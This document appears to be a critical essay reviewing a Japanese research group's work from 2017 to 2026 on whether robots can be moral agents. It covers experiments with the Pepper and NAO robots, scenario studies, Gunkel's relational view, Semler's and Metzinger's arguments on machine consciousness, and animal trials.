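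Even if further experiments showed that people blame a humanlike Pepper exactly as they blame each other, a critic could reply that this is only a fact about people. Children scold a table when they bump their heads on it, though the table has done nothing wrong. The group's own results strengthen the objection. The group argues that a moral agent needs an inner world, and a program that makes one handle follow another is a very poor candidate for having one. By that standard, participants who held the program responsible were probably mistaken.

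People's attributions of mind also change with how a robot behaves. In Swiderska and Kuester's *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, people read stories or watched animations about robots, and consistently ascribed less of a mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. If agency depended only on people's attributions, a robot would become less of an agent by hurting someone, which is when its responsibility matters most.

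One could reply that the experiment was meant to find the conditions under which people attribute agency to a robot, as the 2017 poster states, and never to prove that Pepper is an agent. That is a good question, but answering it doesn't support the argument from irreplaceability, and Shibata's final report presents the experiments as partial confirmation of that thesis.

In 2022 Shibata replied more boldly that there is nothing further for people to get wrong. On this view, morality is a human invention with no independent reality, and whether a being has a first-person perspective or acts autonomously depends, for moral purposes, on how others regard it. Inohara compares this view to one the American philosopher Hilary Putnam defended in 1964, that people decide rather than discover whether a suitably humanlike robot is conscious.

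I do not think Shibata can hold this without qualification.

In the same talk, Shibata warns that people are so quick to see humanity in things that they may wrongly take a remote-controlled android for a moral agent because of its looks. If that judgement is wrong, regarding something as a moral agent is not enough to make it one. The natural repair is to count only the judgements people would make if they knew how the machine worked. Experimenters could test this by telling participants, before the trolley problem, that Pepper was merely copying them.

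### The relational objection

The American philosopher David Gunkel would object to the group's approach. Tachibana (立花, 2023) sets out Gunkel's case in *関係に基づいた非-人間的なものへの道徳的地位の付与とその難点*. The usual approach is to pick a property, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and grant moral standing to whatever has it. Gunkel objects that nobody agrees on what consciousness is, that nobody could check whether a robot had it, and that building a machine able to suffer in order to give it rights would be wrong. Drawing on Emmanuel Levinas, he argues instead that people first find themselves having to respond to another being and only afterwards work out what sort of being it is.

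The group requires a robot to have an inner world but defines that world as something others cannot directly experience, which makes it hard to check whether a robot has one. Gunkel mainly asks whether robots are moral patients, meaning whether people owe them anything. In his 2019 report, Nagataki insists that a robot that lives with people must bear responsibility as well as be an object of sympathy. Someone can feel obliged to respond to a crying baby without knowing much about babies, but blaming someone involves a claim about what that person knew and chose.

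The group is also closer to Gunkel in practice than in theory. The handle experiment is highly relational, since the group looked for moral standing in what happens between two partners. Shibata went further in 2022, keeping the inner world as a condition but leaving others to judge whether a robot meets it. This mostly avoids the problem of checking, but it also makes the inner world much less a matter of fact than the 2017 argument seemed to require.

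Tachibana's own criticism of Gunkel gives the group's position some support. If someone grows attached to a pet robot and feels bound to protect it, the neighbours must still decide whether they owe the robot anything, and what to do if its interests conflict with somebody else's. Moral standing, like responsibility, has to hold for third parties, and Shibata's requirement of a shared community with mutual rights and duties had allowed for them from the start.

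Shibata wants people to decide deliberately which beings belong to that community, much as they make laws, and to include any robot that shows a minimal understanding of other minds. Inohara suspects that this is circular, because to treat something as having a mind is to treat it as "we" treat each other, and "we" are the ones who already treat each other that way. A decision could break the circle, but the existing members would make it without the robots.

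## A moral theory for humans, animals and machines, 2019 to 2026

From April 2019 to March 2024, Nagataki led a project on the rules a community would need for living together if it admitted a robot as a member. Six of his seven co-researchers had helped write the 2017 irreplaceability argument, and the seventh was the psychologist Juri Kato.

In the first annual report, Nagataki asks what the main theses of a new moral theory would be for a society that can accept beings such as intelligent robots as moral agents. The grant's reviewers thought this urgent because people's ideas about life and death, good and evil and the meaning of life rest on the conditions humans have lived under so far. The project aimed to explain the origin of morality, find the conditions for a robot to be a moral agent, and give a "robotic" explanation of moral luck.

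### Origins and luck

The group started from the idea that bodily sympathy was important to the origin of morality. Shibata later outlined a more political account, in which early human groups needed rules to settle conflicts of interest, maintain rank and keep discipline against enemies. People made these rules without a formal contract, and bodily reactions and emotional attitudes made them feel natural, with help from ritual, religion and art. The two accounts are compatible, since sympathy could be one of the reactions that made the rules stick, but Shibata explicitly presents the political account as only a sketch.

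Moral luck is the puzzle that people blame each other for things that are partly outside their control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in two 1976 papers. Suppose two drivers skip a brake check. One hits and kills a child who runs in front of the car, while the other gets home without incident. Most people blame the first driver far more, although both were equally careless. Nagel extended the point to the situations people happen to face and the characters they happen to have.

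The part about character is harder with robots, because a robot's whole character comes from its makers and its training. Shibata answers that a program limits a robot much as instinct limits a dog, and that humans cannot rewrite all of their instincts either.

Robots could also help show how results affect blame. When people blame the unlucky driver more, they may suspect that he was a little more careless. With two copies of the same program in the same state, that suspicion would have no basis, so any difference in blame would be due to the result alone. This would be a good experiment, but Nagataki's reports for the first three years do not describe one.

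KAKEN lists two essays on luck that Nagataki wrote for *Modern Times*. The first, from 2022, is on whether technology can control luck, and whether it should. The second, from 2023, is on technology, desire, pain and what lies beyond the control of "natural luck". Natural luck presumably includes things like illness and inborn talent. Controlling it might make life fairer, but the American philosopher Michael Sandel has argued that genetic technology also enlarges responsibility, because parents who could have chosen a child's traits become answerable for what used to be chance.

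### Two lists of conditions

In 2019 the group sorted its conditions for robot agency into broad types. In the 2021 report, Nagataki named three specific conditions: bodily similarity, irreplaceability and concern for fragility. In a talk in October 2022, Shibata proposed embodiment, a first-person viewpoint and autonomy, explicitly as an alternative to the project's list.

The Japanese term for the first of Nagataki's conditions, 身体的同形性, literally means having the same bodily form. Shibata rejects any requirement that a robot look human, arguing that people would accept a lookalike without checking the other conditions. Shibata thinks a body matters because it makes communication possible. The candidate should sense roughly what humans sense, be roughly human-sized, and answer at a reasonable speed. Something as big as the Andromeda nebula would fail, as would a being that took centuries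 to answer a simple question.

If "same form" means the same shape, the lists conflict, since a talking machine shaped like a filing cabinet could satisfy Shibata but not Nagataki. If it means similar abilities to sense and move, the lists largely agree. The second reading fits the group's earlier work better, because in 2017 the group had asked for similar abilities.

Shibata derives irreplaceability from the other two conditions. The first-person viewpoint is the inner world of the 2017 argument. A being is autonomous if it acts on its own desires and beliefs without anyone forcing it, and believes that it does so. A dog meets only the first half of this definition, and a remote-controlled robot tricked into believing it is free meets only the second.

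The robot must also know its reasons as a person reaching for a cup knows why they are reaching, without watching their arm. Working out the cause from its own sensors would not count. This solves the 2017 argument's problem with babies, who do not understand themselves as acting for reasons.

The lists differ most clearly on fragility. Shibata drops deep concern for other people's vulnerability from the conditions and treats it as desirable instead. Shibata thinks a "super-Spartan" society that pushed disabled people to its margins would be cruel, and would not want to live in it, but would still consider it a moral community if most of its members accepted its rules. Concern for others depends on the ability to imagine oneself in their place, which Shibata thinks education can strengthen.

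Shibata is right about agency. People hold a ruthless murderer responsible, and they blame the murderer more for lacking concern. But the project's question was what would let a society *accept* robots as moral agents, and a society may reasonably want more from a new member than the capacity to be blamed.

### The scenario studies

The pandemic stopped most face-to-face experiments in 2020, so the group moved online and asked people to judge robots in written stories. In that year's report, Nagataki writes that, unexpectedly, participants who readily granted robots an inner life tended to find the robots' moral judgements unpleasant. The report gives no figures, so the tendency may be slight.

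This finding still fits poorly with the theory that an inner life helps a robot gain acceptance. One possible explanation is that people more easily accept a decision about who should die from a machine that seems only to calculate than from one that seems to have opinions. Another is that people who attribute more of an inner life to robots may react more strongly to them in general. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to vary the robot's apparent inner life between groups instead of comparing people who already see robots differently.

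The 2021 study built bodily similarity, irreplaceability and concern for fragility into stories and gave participants a moral dilemma. Nagataki reports that participants rated the robot the same as a human in all four scenarios. KAKEN lists a 2022 conference paper by Kato and seven colleagues that almost certainly describes the same study. Its subject is moral judgements of a robot when scenarios manipulate the three conditions.

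"The same" could mean here that researchers looked for a difference and failed to find one, or that they showed any difference is too small to matter, which is much harder. Suppose 30 people rate a robot and another 30 rate a human on a seven-point scale, and ratings typically vary by a point and a half around the average. If the true difference is half a point, a standard test will miss it about three times in four. To show equivalence, researchers must decide in advance the largest difference they will ignore, then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely within that limit.

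Nagataki's summary gives no sample size, averages or limit of this kind, so it supports only the weaker conclusion that the group did not detect a difference. Bertram Malle and colleagues did find one in a 2015 American study, in which people blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several.

Even if the equivalence is real, it raises a doubt about the three conditions. If the four stories differed in which conditions the robot met, and people judged it the same way every time, the conditions made no visible difference to their judgements. The crucial comparison would be a robot that met none of them. If people judged that robot like a human too, we would learn from the study about dilemmas, or how people fill in questionnaires, but very little about what makes a robot an agent.

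In the trolley problem, a robot may leave the lever alone. Shibata counts this as an act of omission only if the robot foresees the deaths, believes they will follow if it does nothing, and believes it could act. A robot that thinks the workers will die whatever it does therefore hasn't committed an act of omission. Two cases in which a robot leaves the lever alone can call for different verdicts, depending on what the robot believes.

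### Talking, and solving quizzes, with a robot

Nagataki also argued in 2021 that a robot can be a moral agent only if it is more than a tool, and that this requires a "co-creative" relationship with people. The group tested dialogues that prompted people to blend two concepts into a new one, the way "houseboat" combines a house and a boat. The dialogues made the robot seem more human and stimulated creative thinking.

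Zhou, Hashimoto and Li (2023) describe a very similar study in *思考を喚起するロボットと人間の対話の印象に関する研究*. They found that blending dialogues, and dialogues about what two concepts have in common, scored high on a questionnaire about how much the robot had motivated people to think. This makes the robot useful, but a robot can be a good brainstorming partner without being able to bear responsibility for its actions.

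Another experiment, from 2022, had 27 graduate students (10 Japanese and 17 Chinese) solve a quiz with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Hashimoto explains that the researchers varied what the student and the robot shared, such as a feeling or an object, to see whether this changed how irreplaceable the robot seemed. This differs from the irreplaceability in the 2017 argument, since a teddy bear can be irreplaceable to a child without anyone holding it responsible for anything.

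By 2024 the group had turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Konno and eight colleagues studied how dialogue using such a model affects people's judgements of what a robot does in a moral dilemma. The study returned to the group's earliest idea of giving a robot a personality through conversation, which had failed with prewritten scripts. A language model can respond to what a person says, but it can also generate excuses for the robot's action. If people judge a robot more kindly after talking to it, they may have come to see it as an agent, or they may just have heard a good reason for pulling the lever. A control group that read the same reason on paper could help separate these explanations.

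### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

The 2021 report treats phenomenal consciousness as a possible necessary condition of moral agency. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to have a headache. The group was also looking for philosophical reasons to think that an artefact could have such experiences.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that the condition is unnecessary. A moral agent must be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and Semler thinks a being could do all four without feeling anything. In one example, a woman believes that Switzerland is a country and so takes her passport to Zurich. The belief guides what she does, but holding it doesn't feel like anything. Semler argues that an agent does need *access* consciousness,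 which means that information is available to its memory and reasoning.

The woman with the passport has other experiences, so the example cannot show that a creature with none would have beliefs. But Semler also points out that the leading theories define belief by inner representations, patterns of behaviour or causes and effects, and none of these seems to require feeling. Nagataki's group would need to explain what these theories are missing.

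In a 2023 lecture, Hashimoto argued that following a list of rights and wrongs does not make anything a moral agent, because an agent must grasp what being good is. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, in which someone feeling their way with a stick at first notices the knocks against their palm, and with practice notices the ground at the tip instead. Similarly, an agent might use bodily experiences of good and bad to reach a general understanding of morality. Hashimoto thinks robots might be able to do this, but AI systems without bodies probably could not.

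This is a plausible account of how humans learn morality, and it fits well with Nagataki's work on the body, but it doesn't show that morality can't be learned another way. People born unable to feel pain still know that it is wrong to hurt others, although they have many other feelings to draw on. On balance, Semler has the stronger argument, at least until someone identifies a part of moral understanding that a being without experience could never have.

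### Halting, steering or living together

If moral agents have to be conscious, then making robots moral agents would require making them conscious, which some philosophers think would be wrong. In *Artificial suffering*, the German philosopher of mind Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He feared an explosion of suffering, and wanted to refine the ban gradually as evidence came in.

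Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, bases the case for caution on uncertainty about machine consciousness, so the argument does not depend on conscious machines being likely. No theory of consciousness has wide support, so nobody can establish whether a given machine is conscious. A conscious machine could have its preferences frustrated and be unable to distance itself from the resulting bad state. Metzinger cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who estimate that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is much higher than 0.1%, and that people should start to take such a risk seriously at a probability much lower than that.

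Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, replied that the 2021 argument was unsound. The version published that December attributes the problem to a category error. In a signed comment on the preprint, *Review of: "Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology"*, Nagataki (2024) found the criticism sound but suggested another, which would assume that people will eventually develop conscious artefacts and look for ways to build a social relationship with them.

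Nagataki also asked for a fuller account of the nature of pain, saying it is so private that we can make "only an intuitive guess" about whether anyone else feels it. This is hard to reconcile with Nagataki's earlier view that people can see each other's mental states directly in their behaviour. It also supports Metzinger's argument, because if people can only guess whether a machine is in pain, they have a good reason to hesitate before making such machines in large numbers.

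Nagataki had already taken a broader position in the 2021 report on AI and robots in general, arguing that a desirable society balances freedom and equality, and that future cyborgs and robots will threaten both because they will be overwhelmingly more capable than ordinary humans. Nagataki thinks the history of innovation makes it obvious that the common proposals, to control technology for human benefit alone or to stop its progress, will not work for long. A moral theory must therefore be able to cope with the gap in capability.

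History is more mixed than that. Governments have almost eliminated the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being, decades after Dolly the sheep. Nagataki could reply that industry had substitutes for those chemicals and that cloning people offers little profit or military advantage, whereas AI offers a lot of both. That is a fair reason to doubt that a halt would last forever. But Metzinger asked for a ban on one kind of research until 2050, and even a ban that eventually fails may give researchers decades to work out the theory that Nagataki says is missing.

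Steering is even harder to dismiss, because people would create the gap in ability, and designers will decide whether a robot has desires that can clash with human ones. It is hard to see how a society could balance freedom and equality between humans and machines without controlling such choices. Nagataki's objection is strongest against control for human benefit alone, which would be unjust to a machine that really was a moral patient.

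The social approach also carries a danger. Metzinger thinks the most immediate risk is "social hallucinations", in which many people wrongly believe that machines are conscious, and he suggests forbidding language models to call themselves "I". The group's handle experiment suggests this could happen easily, because people treated a robot as a moral partner after it had only followed their movements. Preparing to live with conscious machines is still sensible, because a ban on building them might fail somewhere, but people can prepare while also trying not to build them yet.

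The gap in ability also raises a problem for Shibata's list. H. L. A. Hart, whose plain facts about human life Shibata had used in 2010, observed that even the strongest person must sometimes sleep, and so has a reason to accept rules that protect everybody. A machine that never sleeps and outperforms everyone may have no such reason. Shibata expects agents to respect the freedom of others because they want the same treatment, but a being that doesn't need anybody's respect could refuse to respect others. In a super-Spartan society led by robots, humans would be the weak members at the margins. Concern for fragility may not be necessary for agency, but humans would be reckless not to require it of machines like these.

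### Pigs and metasapiens

By 2023 the project had expanded to animals. Two more *Modern Times* essays appeared that year, one on when a robot becomes a moral agent and one on the pigs that European courts once put on trial. Allegra Laboratory, an anthropology website, describes how secular courts tried animals along with people for bestiality. They acquitted one donkey for its virtuous conduct and burned other animals alongside the human offenders. Church courts tried insects, mostly at the request of desperate farmers, and could excommunicate them.

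These trials are a good test of Shibata's view that a being's autonomy depends on how others regard it. A pig cannot understand its own desires and beliefs as reasons for what it did, so it ought to fail the autonomy condition, but the courts evidently regarded pigs as responsible for their actions. To say that the courts were wrong, one needs facts about what pigs can understand, not just about how people regard them.

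The eight researchers presented a paper in 2024 whose title calls for "a new moral conception for a society of diversity" that embraces animals, intelligent machines "and beyond". Most animals are moral patients but not moral agents, so a theory built around responsibility would have little to offer them. Concern for fragility is the most promising of the 2021 conditions here, because animals are fragile whether or not they can be held responsible for anything.

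Nagataki used the word "metasapiens" in the titles of two talks, one in 2024 on conscious machines and "an inclusive society for metasapiens", and one in 2025, with Hashimoto, Kashiwabata, Konno and T. Tachibana, on a moral theory for such a society. The word probably covers the cyborgs and intelligent robots that the 2021 report calls near-future beings. It is less clear whether it includes animals or unenhanced humans. Another 2025 talk, on the philosophy of "diverse embodiment", suggests that Nagataki was moving away from bodily similarity as a condition, since a society of beings with very different bodies could hardly require them all to have the same form.

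The newest items in KAKEN's list of Nagataki's work date from 2025. According to the grant record, the current project on a new physicalism began in June of that year and runs until March 2028, with a budget of 6.5 million yen. The "superstructure" in its title is probably something like mind and culture, and the "substructure" something like the physical body. Nagataki's keywords in KAKEN include both terms, along with "grounding" and "de-grounding". In cognitive science, grounding is the connection between symbols and the things a body can perceive and handle. If the keywords belong to this project, Nagataki has returned to the 2007 problem of how abstract thought grows out of perception. The project also bears on robots, because a physicalist who thinks moral agents must be conscious has to explain what kinds of physical system could have experiences.
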